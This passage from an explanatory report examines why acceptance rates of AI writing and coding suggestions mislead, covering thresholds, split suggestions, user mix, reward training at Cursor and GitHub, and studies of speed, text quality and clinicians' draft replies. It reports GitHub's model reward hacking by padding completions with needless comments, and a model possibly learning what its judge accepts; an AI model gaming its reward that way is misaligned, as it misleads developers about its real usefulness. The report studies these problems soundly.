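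Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from prose in *MindCopilot*. They asked 30 people to write with several versions of an assistant that all used the same language model. One version offered suggestions at fixed points and took account of what the writer had accepted before. Another also adapted when and how it made suggestions. The acceptance rate was 21.6% with the first and 27.9% with the second. People spent almost the same time editing with each, 31.1 and 31.3 minutes, so better timing did not make the work faster, though it may have made it more pleasant.

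### Cutting suggestions into pieces

A team can also raise the rate by splitting suggestions into shorter ones. Suppose an assistant shows ten suggestions of two sentences each, and writers accept three of them, so the rate is 30%. The team then cuts each suggestion in half and shows the second sentence only to writers who have accepted the first. If everyone makes the same choices as before, the assistant shows ten first sentences and three second sentences, and writers accept six of the 13. The rate rises to 46%, but the same text ends up in the document, and writers press Tab twice as often.

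In practice the rate might rise further, because a writer who rejects a two-sentence suggestion may still want its first sentence. If that is true of two of the seven rejected suggestions, writers accept five first sentences, see five second sentences and accept three of those. They have then accepted eight of 15 suggestions, or 53%. This time writers do benefit, since they get two usable sentences that they would otherwise have had to type, but the benefit is much smaller than the change in the rate suggests.

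Mozannar and colleagues predicted that a system which always chose the suggestion most likely to be accepted would offer one line at a time, because the first line of a passage is more likely to be right than the whole passage. To test this, they trained a model to predict acceptance and applied it to 164 short programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, they cut the correct solution off at every possible point and checked which piece the model rated most likely to be accepted. Since every piece was correct, the most useful suggestion was the complete solution.

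When the model was given only a description of the problem, its ratings did not favour any length. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, the piece it rated highest fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems. For at least 40, that piece was the first token, a single word or symbol. The researchers caution that they trained the model only on suggestions Copilot had shown, so its bias towards short suggestions may come from Copilot.

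### Favouring short and obvious text

The rate can also rise because an assistant makes shorter, safer suggestions. Suppose one version offers 100 six-word phrases and writers accept 20, while another offers 100 single words and writers accept 50. The second version has a higher acceptance rate, 50% against 20%, but it has supplied only 50 words to the first version's 120.

Confidence thresholds push assistants toward shorter suggestions because each added word makes the whole suggestion less likely to be right. After "Thank you for", a model might give "your" a probability of 80% and then, if "your" is right, give "quick" a probability of 50%. Multiplying the two gives "your quick" a probability of 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant would offer "your" but leave out "quick", which would have saved more typing.

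A team can correct for length, but this also has drawbacks. Chitnis and colleagues took the square root of the probability of two-word suggestions, which in this example raises 40% to 63%. But their system saved less typing when it offered both one-word and two-word suggestions than when it offered only single words. Even an ideal chooser, given the text the user was about to write, saved fewer characters, because two-word candidates sometimes pushed the correct single word off the list. Longer suggestions are therefore not always more useful, even though the acceptance rate doesn't account for their length.

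Predictability also affects acceptance, separately from length. Writers can accept "Best wishes" at the end of an email without much thought, but "I can't support this plan" has to match their opinion. An assistant that offers more stock phrases and fewer opinions could have a higher acceptance rate and still leave writers to write all the difficult sentences themselves. The link between length and acceptance also varies between products. Jiang and colleagues found hardly any difference in length between the suggestions that programmers accepted and those they rejected.

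### A change in users or tasks

The rate is an average over different people and kinds of work, so it moves when the mix changes. Suppose writers accept 40% of suggestions in routine emails and 10% in reports, and the assistant shows equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 25%. A year later, writers accept only 36% in emails and 8% in reports, but emails now account for 80% of the suggestions. The overall rate has risen to about 30%, even though writers are accepting a smaller share in both kinds of writing. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox.

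Losing customers can also raise the rate. Imagine 100 writers who all see the same number of suggestions. Half of them like the assistant and accept 40%, while the other half like it less and accept 10%, so the overall rate is again 25%. If 30 of the less satisfied writers cancel, the rate among those who remain is 31%, which would look like an improvement on a chart that showed only acceptance.

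Acceptance rates vary with the kind of work. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot's rate is higher in Python than in some other languages, so an influx of Python programmers could raise it. For prose, Fang and colleagues used a language model to simulate writers' decisions about suggested continuations of 60 published articles. The best-performing model, when given only the text so far, had a simulated acceptance rate of 21% in scientific writing and 12% in creative writing. Rates also rose towards the end of an article, where the earlier text gives more clues about what will follow. If a company's customers started using its assistant for long technical documents instead of short stories, its acceptance rate would probably rise.

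Acceptance also depends on what a person is doing when the suggestion appears. Someone busy thinking may reject a suggestion she would have accepted a minute later. In earlier research that Mozannar and colleagues describe, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, choosing from twelve activities. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the usage data alone, and 84% of the time when it also had the programmers' labels.

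An A/B test rules out most of these causes of a higher acceptance rate, but not thresholds, splitting or shorter suggestions, because these are part of the version being tested. The new version will have a higher acceptance rate, and the result will be statistically sound. To find out why the rate is higher, the team needs other figures, such as coverage and the number of words accepted.

### Training a model on acceptance

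In the examples so far, people set the threshold or chose the length. A company can also train the model on users' decisions, and the model may then learn to raise the rate in similar ways without anyone intending it. The clearest public description of this training comes from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain explains that the Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and that it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

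Cursor trains this model by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries out different actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Training makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. In Jain's simplified example, the model receives 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing it is:

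0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A model that maximizes expected reward will therefore show only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of being accepted. The team doesn't need a separate filter and can move the threshold by changing the rewards. For instance, rewards of 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection would set the threshold at 50%.

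Cursor trains the model in a short, repeating cycle. It releases a version to users, records which suggestions they accept, and uses the results to adjust the model. It must release the adjusted model before adjusting it again, because the method needs data on the current version's choices. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours, so users receive new versions throughout the day.

Cursor's simplified reward is a better target than the acceptance rate. Suppose the model has one suggestion with a 90% chance of acceptance and another with 40%. Showing both instead of only the first lowers the expected acceptance rate from 90% to 65%, but raises the expected reward from 0.65 to 0.80. A model trained on the rate would hide the second suggestion, while the reward encourages the model to show it.

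The simplified reward still has the problem of splitting, because a user who accepts a suggestion in two halves generates 0.75 twice. Jain says the actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving elsewhere in the code to suggest more. Cursor has not published the formula.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures describe the same amount of work, users accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the increase in the rate came from the model making fewer suggestions.

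But users were also rejecting far fewer suggestions. Cursor has not published the rate itself, so suppose it was 25% at first. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users would have accepted 250 and rejected 750. With the new model they would see 790, accept 253 and reject 537, which is 213 fewer rejections. Jain presents this as the purpose of the change, because wrong suggestions break programmers' concentration. An ordinary filter usually removes some wanted suggestions along with the unwanted ones, so keeping the number of acceptances steady is an achievement. The figures don't show how long the accepted suggestions were or whether programmers finished their work any sooner.

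### GitHub's experience

GitHub has published comparable figures for three 2025 updates to Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code. For each update, it gives the change in how often the feature showed suggestions and in how often users accepted them. Multiplying the two gives the approximate change in the number of accepted suggestions.

| Change | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
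|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, lighter filter on stored data | −25% | +26% | −6% |
| Mozannar and colleagues, stricter filter on stored data | −53% | +69% | −20% |
| Jain, new Cursor Tab model | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April update | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May update | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November update | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of GitHub's three updates, the April update had the smallest effect on the acceptance rate but was the only one after which users accepted more suggestions. The November update raised the rate most, but users accepted slightly fewer suggestions afterward. Ranking the three updates by acceptance rate would give the opposite order to ranking them by the number of accepted suggestions.

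Neither ranking shows which update was best. Some users had complained that the feature made too many suggestions, and GitHub designed the May update to make fewer. Users hid suggestions less often after every update, with a 26% drop after the November one. Other users wanted more suggestions, however, and GitHub concludes that no single setting suits everyone.

Another language model graded the suggestions in the later stages of this feature's training, and GitHub did not train it directly on acceptance. But GitHub produces dozens of candidate models a month, tries the most promising on users, and considers acceptance among other measures when deciding which to release. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty without finding one good enough to replace the May model. Choosing from many candidates can favour the same shortcuts as training on acceptance, if acceptance has enough weight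 in the choice.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot's ordinary code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which users said didn't meet their needs. GitHub now also optimises for other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. A new model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and reduced delay by 35%.

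GitHub's new approach rewarded the model for the quality, relevance and helpfulness of its suggestions, but an early version produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well without doing what its makers wanted. The company added penalties for needless comments. It does not say which part of the reward caused the problem, but the episode shows that a model can pad its suggestions as well as shorten them.

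### Learning prose suggestions from acceptance

Makers of prose assistants have published nothing as detailed, but an academic experiment shows how such training could work. In his Harvard dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, Arnold (2020) tried to learn from acceptance data which phrases writers would welcome. He wanted designers to be able to change the style of suggestions without making them seem irrelevant. The reward was the number of words a writer accepted from a suggestion, so a useful phrase counted for more than a useful word. Unlike Cursor's, it included no penalty for a rejected suggestion.

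Testing every candidate system on real writers would take too long, so Arnold estimated how well each would do from data on a single system. That system chose its phrases partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. If it had a 2% chance of offering "the staff was friendly" at a given point in the text, and a candidate system would have a 6% chance, each word that a writer accepted from the phrase would count three times towards the candidate's score. Arnold capped this multiplier, typically at ten, so that a few rare phrases could not dominate the result.

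He first tried the method on a simulated writer who liked long words. The system soon learned to offer phrases the writer accepted more often, and with enough data it performed slightly better than estimated. The method worked when the writer's preferences were simple and consistent.

Arnold then paid 74 people to write reviews of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, with a keyboard that suggested six-word phrases. Writers could accept any number of words from the start of a phrase. They accepted at least one word from 2,099 of the 29,958 suggestions they saw, or 7%. Yet 3,745 of the 5,125 words in the finished reviews, or 73%, came from suggestions.

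These two figures are compatible because the keyboard produced new suggestions constantly, even in the middle of a word, so writers had many chances to ignore them. In two-thirds of acceptances, they took only the first word. They took all six words from just 107 suggestions, or 0.4% of those shown. A team could easily raise the rate above 7% by offering suggestions less often, but this might well reduce the help writers received.

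Arnold's system learned from the reviews to prefer long words and pronouns and to avoid suggesting punctuation. He estimated that writers would accept more words from the improved system than from the original, and the estimated advantage also appeared in reviews he had kept out of the training data. But he never gave the improved system to writers, so nobody knows whether they would actually have accepted more words or written better reviews. Arnold notes that the same method could use a different reward, such as writing speed or a reader's rating of the text.

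Fang and colleagues went further in 2026 by replacing the writers with a language model that judges each suggestion in three stages. It checks first whether the suggestion is a correct continuation, then whether it fits the style, and finally whether it matches the intended meaning. A suggestion that fails any stage counts as rejected. If such a judge were reliable, a team could test thousands of suggestions without showing any of them to users.

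The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with experts' decisions on about 1,200 suggestions. The two agreed in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the language model. But high agreement is easy to reach when most suggestions get the same verdict. If experts rejected 80% of suggestions, a judge that rejected everything would agree with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was between 0.15 and 0.25, so it was only a little better than chance at predicting which suggestions the experts would accept.

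Fang and colleagues nevertheless used the judge to train a small language model, with simulated acceptance as the only reward. When the model worked from the text alone, its simulated acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to between 8% and 9%, about half the rate of the best larger model they tested. A second automatic measure suggested that its text would also need less editing. But the same judge was used to train and score the model, and no writers tried it. Because the judge's kappa was 0.25 at best, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what the judge accepts, which may not be what writers want.

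## Does accepting more suggestions make writing faster or better?

A writer who accepts a suggestion saves some typing, but she also spends time reading suggestions that she then rejects. The times in Mozannar and colleagues' formula for the minimum chance of acceptance also give the average value of one shown suggestion, in seconds:

Value = *p* × (time saved − expected repair time) − reading time

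Here *p* is the chance that she accepts it. Reading time stands outside the brackets because she spends it whether or not she accepts.

Suppose every suggestion takes 1.5 seconds to read, whether or not it is accepted, and an accepted one saves 4 seconds of typing but takes 1 second to fix on average. Each acceptance saves 3 seconds before counting reading time, so the writer has to accept half of the suggestions to break even (1.5 ÷ 3 = 50%). If she accepted only 27%, the rate in the 2022 Copilot data, she would lose an average of about 0.7 seconds per suggestion shown.

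If nothing else changes, a higher acceptance rate makes the assistant more valuable. In this example, every ten additional percentage points save the writer another 0.3 seconds per suggestion. But she may be accepting more because she reads more carefully. If her acceptance rate rises from 27% to 40% while her average reading time rises from 1.5 to 2 seconds, she loses 0.8 seconds per suggestion, slightly more than before.

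By the time a writer decides whether to accept a suggestion, she has already read it. It then makes sense to accept it if fixing it would take less time than typing the text herself. Each acceptance can therefore be sensible even if the assistant slows her down overall, because reading all the suggestions can take more time than the accepted ones save.

The break-even acceptance rate depends heavily on how long people take to read a suggestion, and estimates of that time differ widely. Chitnis and colleagues measured a delay of about 50 milliseconds for a wrong suggestion. At that delay, accepting 2% of suggestions would be enough to break even in the example. In an experiment described below, people writing their own emails took 2.4 seconds on average to accept a single suggested phrase. If they spent that long on every suggestion, they would need to accept 80% to break even.

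### Typing speed on phones, tablets and computers

Most of the evidence on speed comes from studies of phone keyboards that suggest single words. Researchers usually give people sentences to copy and measure how quickly they type.

Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, compared a keyboard that always showed suggestions, one that never did, and one that showed them only when they were likely enough to be right. People pressed fewer keys when the keyboard showed suggestions more readily, and they preferred it that way. But they typed more slowly on average, because looking at the suggestions and choosing one took longer than the typing it replaced.

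In a much larger study published in 2019, 37,370 volunteers each typed 15 sentences on their own phones. Those who used no typing aids averaged 34.8 words a minute, those who used only word suggestions averaged 32.8, and those who used only autocorrection, which changes words automatically, averaged 43.4. Sunjun Kim, one of the researchers, explains in Aalto University's *smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* that thinking about the suggestions often takes longer than typing the remaining letters.

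These averages compare different people, however, so suggestions may not have caused the difference. Slow typists have more to gain from suggestions and may use them more for that reason. In *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) accounted for each person's natural typing speed. In data from 15,162 mobile device users, slower typists used suggestions more often, and using them made those typists even slower.

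In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) tested whether more accurate suggestions would solve the problem. They controlled accuracy, which they defined as the largest share of characters a typist could avoid typing by accepting each correct word as soon as it appeared. For example, if "quickly" appears after the typist has entered "qu", accepting it saves six of eight characters, counting the space, so the accuracy for that word is 75%.

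The experiment divided 36 participants into three groups, whose word suggestions were 10%, 50% or 90% accurate. Participants first typed ten phrases without suggestions, which gave the researchers a natural speed for comparison. Each person then copied 20 phrases on a computer, 20 on a tablet and 20 on a phone held in one hand, with three suggested words displayed.

| Device | Speed without suggestions | Speed with suggestions, average of all accuracies | Suggestions accepted per phrase |
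|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 76.5 words a minute | 68.2 | 0.3 |
| Tablet | 35.0 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| Phone | 29.9 | 30.8 | 1.9 |

People accepted more suggestions when the suggestions were more accurate. On phones and tablets, they accepted fewer than 0.5 suggestions per phrase at 10% accuracy and more than 3.3 at 90%. At 90% accuracy, phone users avoided 62% of their typing, but only the slower typists wrote faster. On a computer, people didn't write faster even at 90% accuracy.

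Existing software was much less accurate than that. Roy and colleagues measured Apple's word suggestions at the time and found an accuracy of 69% with three suggestions displayed. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a better model doesn't shorten the time people need to look at a word and decide whether to accept it.

People also lost time to suggestions they did not accept. Computer users accepted about one suggestion in every three phrases and still typed 11% more slowly than without suggestions. The fastest typist in the experiment, who was in the 10% group, slowed by 79 words a minute. Unlike other fast typists, this person kept looking for the few useful suggestions and accepted many of them. The experiment's design may have caused part of the general slowdown, since computer users had to look at the bottom of the screen and press a number key to accept a suggestion,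 whereas most computer programs show suggestions at the cursor.

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, by Li and Feit (2026), gives some reasons why using suggestions takes so much time. Typists look at the suggestions more often than they choose one, and while looking they can't check what they have typed. Choosing a word can take up to three times as long as pressing a key, so a suggestion that saves only two or three letters is seldom worth taking.

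Li and Feit built a simulated typist that learns when to look at the suggestions and when to keep typing. As they made the suggestions more accurate, the typist used them more, but it also relied on them too much and more often failed to find the intended word. The best compromise was an accuracy of 60% to 70%. Roy and colleagues' participants did best at 90% accuracy, so real people may not rely too much on suggestions, or may need more than an hour to start doing so.

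### When suggestions did make people faster

Copying a sentence is an unfavourable test for an assistant because the typist already knows every word. Someone composing a text also has to think of the words, and may already be pausing when a suggestion appears. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to write image captions. Suggestions did increase typing speed, though less for faster typists, and captions written with them were shorter. In a set of 1,291 essay-writing sessions, which the next section discusses, suggestions reduced writing time by 7.5%.

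Suggestions can also help people who find typing difficult, but the results are mixed. Roy and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which people with spinal cord injuries typed with a stick held in the mouth. Word suggestions slowed them down even though each keystroke took considerable effort. A later study found a clear improvement for people who entered text with a trackball.

Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used an on-screen keyboard with either a basic prediction system, based on word frequency, or a more advanced language model. With the advanced system, people typed faster and used 93.6% of the available keystroke savings, compared with 78.2% with the basic one. When people accept more suggestions because the predictions are better, a higher acceptance rate can be a sign of faster writing.

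### Emails with one, three or six suggestions

The rate can also rise because the assistant offers more suggestions at once. For *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a reference. They wrote one email without suggestions and the others with one, three or six suggestions at a time. Each suggestion was a phrase of up to four words from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further on emails.

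In a study by Buschek and colleagues, a list of suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second. The researchers defined the acceptance rate as the share of lists from which the writer accepted a suggestion and kept it in the final email.

| Suggestions in the list | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions that writers modified | Suggested words in the email | Time to find and accept a suggestion | Time per email |
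|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 196 s |
| One | 10% | 26% | 14.7 | 2.4 s | 188 s |
| Three | 15% | 20% | 21.5 | 4.0 s | 209 s |
| Six | 19% | 18% | 19.7 | 5.5 s | 247 s |

The acceptance rate was almost twice as high with six suggestions as with one, but people took 31% longer to write an email. A team that judged these versions by acceptance rate would therefore choose the slowest one. Compared with no suggestions, the small amount of time saved with one suggestion could be due to chance, and so could the difference with three. But emails took significantly longer with six suggestions than with one or none.

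The extra time may have had some benefit. Writers modified fewer of the phrases they accepted when they had more to choose from, which suggests that those phrases were closer to what they wanted. When Buschek and colleagues asked what people had liked, 22% mentioned inspiration and 15% efficiency. About 62% thought three suggestions were the right number, compared with 34% for one and 44% for six. However, nobody rated the finished emails, so the study can't show whether they were any better.

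Non-native speakers of English accepted a suggestion from 17% of lists, and native speakers from 12%. With one suggestion, non-native speakers took 215 seconds per email instead of 234, while native speakers took 148 instead of 140. Neither difference in time is statistically reliable, but the pattern is plausible because someone who has to search for an English phrase can save searching time as well as typing time.

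### Convenience

People may know that suggestions slow them down and accept them anyway because tapping a word is easier than typing it. This is rational if they care more about saving effort than saving a few seconds. Someone on a crowded train, for example, may be happy to take slightly longer over a message if it means fewer taps.

The formula can include this preference. Suppose the writer would spend 2 extra seconds to avoid typing one phrase. In the first example, an accepted suggestion is then worth 5 seconds to her instead of 3, and the break-even rate falls from 50% to 30%. If she accepts 40%, she loses an average of 0.3 seconds on each suggestion shown (0.4 × 3 − 1.5), but by her own standards she still gains the equivalent of 0.5 seconds (0.4 × 5 − 1.5).

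Suggestions can also be convenient in ways that have little to do with how many keys people press. Lehmann and colleagues identified eight ways people use word suggestions, including correcting a mistake and choosing the next word before typing any of it. Li and Feit add that some people leave out capital letters and apostrophes on purpose because they expect to pick the correct form from the list. Others use the list to check a spelling before typing the word themselves.

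Accepting a suggestion is good evidence that the writer preferred it to typing the words at that moment, but it doesn't show that the text improved. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, participants had to reproduce each phrase exactly before moving on, so everyone ended up with the same text, even though some accepted almost no suggestions and others accepted several per phrase.

People may not know how much they give up for the convenience of suggestions. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finding in economics and psychology that people overreact to unlikely events and underreact to likely ones. It reports evidence that people similarly overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance. If a keyboard offers the right word only one time in ten, a person with this bias will check its suggestions more often than is worthwhile.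 If it is right nine times in ten, they will still type many words they could have accepted.

This would make the acceptance rate less sensitive to quality, because good and bad assistants would have more similar rates than they should. Roy and colleagues' results fit only part of this account. At 90% accuracy, their participants left half of the available savings unused. But at 10% and 50% accuracy, they used only about 15% of the available savings, so if they overused poor suggestions, they did so mainly by looking at them.

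A writer who accepts suggestions knowing that they make her slower but more comfortable is getting what she wants. Another who accepts them because she believes they save time may be making a mistake, but the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Readers' ratings of the finished text

*Who Owns the Text?* is one of the few studies that measure both how much suggested text writers accept and how good the finished writing is. Its 176 participants each wrote three texts of at least 200 words in 2025. They had no help with an email proposing a business partnership. They got ordinary AI suggestions for a product feature proposal, and suggestions from "Emma", an assistant presented as a writing coach, for a cover letter. In both assisted tasks, they clicked a button to request one sentence at a time from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

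Two trained people and GPT-4o rated every text from 1 to 7 for sentence structure, vocabulary, coherence and argument. The participants had a reason to write well, because high average ratings could more than double their pay.

| Measure | Proposal with ordinary suggestions, compared with unassisted email | Cover letter with "Emma", compared with unassisted email |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text from AI | 31 percentage points higher | 28 points higher |
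| Rated quality (1–7) | 0.28 lower | 0.18 lower |
| Reported effort (1–7) | 0.88 lower | 0.91 lower |
| Edits | about 47% fewer | about 50% fewer |

Nearly a third of the text came from accepted suggestions, and raters judged the text slightly worse, if anything. Only the difference for the proposal was statistically significant. The comparison is also weak because each kind of help was used for a different task. A proposal may be harder to write well than an email, so the assistance could have improved the proposal even though it was rated lower.

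The study also allows a better comparison, because the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to receive personalised suggestions. These participants submitted a sample of their own writing, and the assistant imitated its style. Personalisation raised the share of text from AI by about five percentage points but changed the quality rating by only 0.01 points. The margin of error was about 0.16 points, so the study could have missed a small improvement but probably not a large one.

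After each task, the writers rated how satisfied they were with their text. In all six groups, which were defined by task order and personalisation, average satisfaction was higher for both assisted texts than for the unassisted email. The raters, however, scored the assisted texts lower than the unassisted email or about the same. The writers may have felt better about the assisted texts because they took less effort, or they may have liked polished phrases that the raters found ordinary. Without personalisation, the assistant often produced stock phrases about "leveraging" expertise and fitting a company's vision.

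The study found no significant difference in writing time, but it could have missed a large one in either direction. People took about five minutes longer to write the proposal than the email, with a margin of error of about 13 minutes.

### Draft replies to patients

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence from everyday work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that patient messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high, often keeping clinicians working past their normal hours. Some hospitals now give clinicians AI drafts to start from, and their software records how long clinicians spend reading each message and writing the reply.

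*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of 122 physicians at a Californian health system. Fifty-two of them volunteered to use the drafts. The researchers randomly chose 25 volunteers to get access immediately and had the other 27 wait three weeks. The remaining 70 physicians had no access and served as a further comparison group.

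With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. They spent 5.9% less time writing, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, these physicians typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70, so the changes amount to roughly 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing. Their replies were also 17.9% longer. Some patients may appreciate longer replies, but the researchers did not ask patients about them.

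An accepted suggestion may contribute little to the final text. In one case, an AI draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the first sentence, which said it was good that the patient's knee had improved. She replaced the rest, writing that an X-ray would probably show little without an injury and that she would rather examine the elbow first. If she had clicked "start with draft", the software would have counted the draft as used, even though she rejected its medical advice.

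In the Dutch hospital study described in the first section, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found a similar exchange of writing time for reading time. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote their replies significantly faster, and their replies contained 86% of the draft's words on average. But they took longer to read before starting, so the total time was about the same. Looking only at the replies that used drafts would make the tool seem a clear success, but in those cases the draft happened to be good, and perhaps the patient's question was easy.

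*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford in the summer of 2023. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. The average time per reply was about 12 seconds longer than in the five weeks before the trial, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after the trial, however, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from an empty page, even if it takes as long. But the trial had no comparison group, so other changes in the clinicians' work could have contributed, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer the second survey.

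Before the trial, clinicians tended to agree that the drafts would save time. Afterwards they agreed almost as much, although the software had recorded no time saved. This suggests that at least some of them were not knowingly giving up time for comfort.

Garcia and colleagues also report results for five groups of clinicians, which allow a rough test of whether the groups that used more drafts gained more. The last column is the net promoter score, a common measure of satisfaction. It is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend the tool (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage who gave it 6 or less.

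| Group | Clinicians | Drafts used | Change in time per reply | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists | 8 | 44% | +54 s | 71 |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 29% | −9 s | 50 |
| Gastroenterology physicians and similar staff | 58 | 24% | +20 s | −19 |
| Primary care physicians and similar staff | 83 | 15% | +9 s | 13 |
| Primary care nurses | 4 | 11% | −28 s | −60 |

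The pharmacists used the largest share of drafts and liked the tool most, but their replies slowed down the most. The primary care nurses used the fewest drafts and liked the tool least, but they replied faster than before. Ranking the groups by use or by satisfaction gives nearly the same order, but ranking them by change in time gives a different one. Several groups are tiny and individuals varied widely, so the pattern could be due to chance. It is consistent with the Copilot survey, in which people who accepted more suggestions felt more productive.

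Drafts can be good even when clinicians use few of them. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, raters often judged AI replies to be at least as informative and clear as clinicians' replies, and sometimes more empathetic. Most of those studies used invented or anonymised messages outside daily practice. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and did not consistently save time. One likely reason is that clinicians have information about their own patients that the AI and outside raters lack.

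### Evidence from programming

Programming offers more direct measurements, because researchers can time a task and test whether the finished code works. In early 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

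The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed they had saved about 20%. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and spent time reading, testing and correcting code they often threw away. In terms of the formula, their reading time was high and the chance of acceptance was modest.

That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's. In a follow-up that METR started later that year and reported on in February 2026, programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and had withheld from the study the tasks for which they most wanted it.

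Neither METR trial tested whether the programmers who accepted more code finished sooner. *The RealHumanEval*, by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), comes closer. In it, 243 programmers solved problems with no AI or with one of seven language models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat. The researchers measured both the programmers' productivity and how often they accepted completions or copied code from the chat.

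Models that scored higher on standard programming tests generally made people more productive, though not in proportion to their scores. How often people accepted or copied code did not follow their performance. A company choosing between these models would therefore have learned more from their test scores than from its users' acceptance rates. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the problems were short, but Hutchison and colleagues also found only a weak link between how often students accepted suggestions and how many tests their code passed.

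## How do suggestions steer what people write?

An assistant can also change what a text says. Suppose a writer has mixed feelings about an office move because it will lengthen her commute. She types "The new office is" and pauses, and before she has decided how to go on, the assistant suggests "a great opportunity to work more closely together". She accepts the suggestion, changes "great" to "good" and adds a sentence about the commute. Without the suggestion, she might have begun with the commute and never called the move an opportunity.

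### How anchoring would work

People who see a house's asking price before estimating its value tend to give an estimate closer to that price than people who haven't seen it. This effect is called anchoring, and suggestions could affect wording in the same way. A suggestion arrives before the writer has finished thinking, so she may start from it and change too little. Her text would then end up closer to the suggestion than if she had worked out her own view first.

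The same email could have come about in other ways. She may already have thought the office was a good opportunity, in which case the suggestion only saved typing. She may have had no firm view and taken the words because they were there. This resembles a default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option one gets by doing nothing. Inline suggestions aren't strictly defaults, because the grey text disappears if the writer keeps typing, but some writers treat them as if they were. Or the suggestion may have reminded her of an advantage she had forgotten, which she then weighed as she would a colleague's remark.

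Experiments can separate some of these explanations. If researchers randomly assign people to get either favourable suggestions or none, and the first group writes more favourably, prior agreement can't be the whole reason. Convenience can't explain changes in text that people typed themselves. To test whether suggestions work by reminding people of arguments, researchers can show the same arguments as a plain list.

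Anchoring is harder to isolate. If it occurs, a suggestion should influence writers less once they have formed a view, so the best test would show the same suggestion to some writers before they had thought about the question and to others afterwards. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Borrowed or kept?*, with 659 people writing essays on public policy. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI became available, then compare their work with the AI's and rewrite. Another was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI.

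On a scale of 1 to 7, raters scored the reasoning in the second essay 0.38 points lower for people who had adopted the AI's text than for those who had never used AI. The effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.28. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The group that began with its own outline did not score lower than the group without AI. However, that group also did more comparing and rewriting, and the study measured later reasoning, not how closely people followed the AI's ideas. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the mechanism.

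### Shorter and more predictable captions

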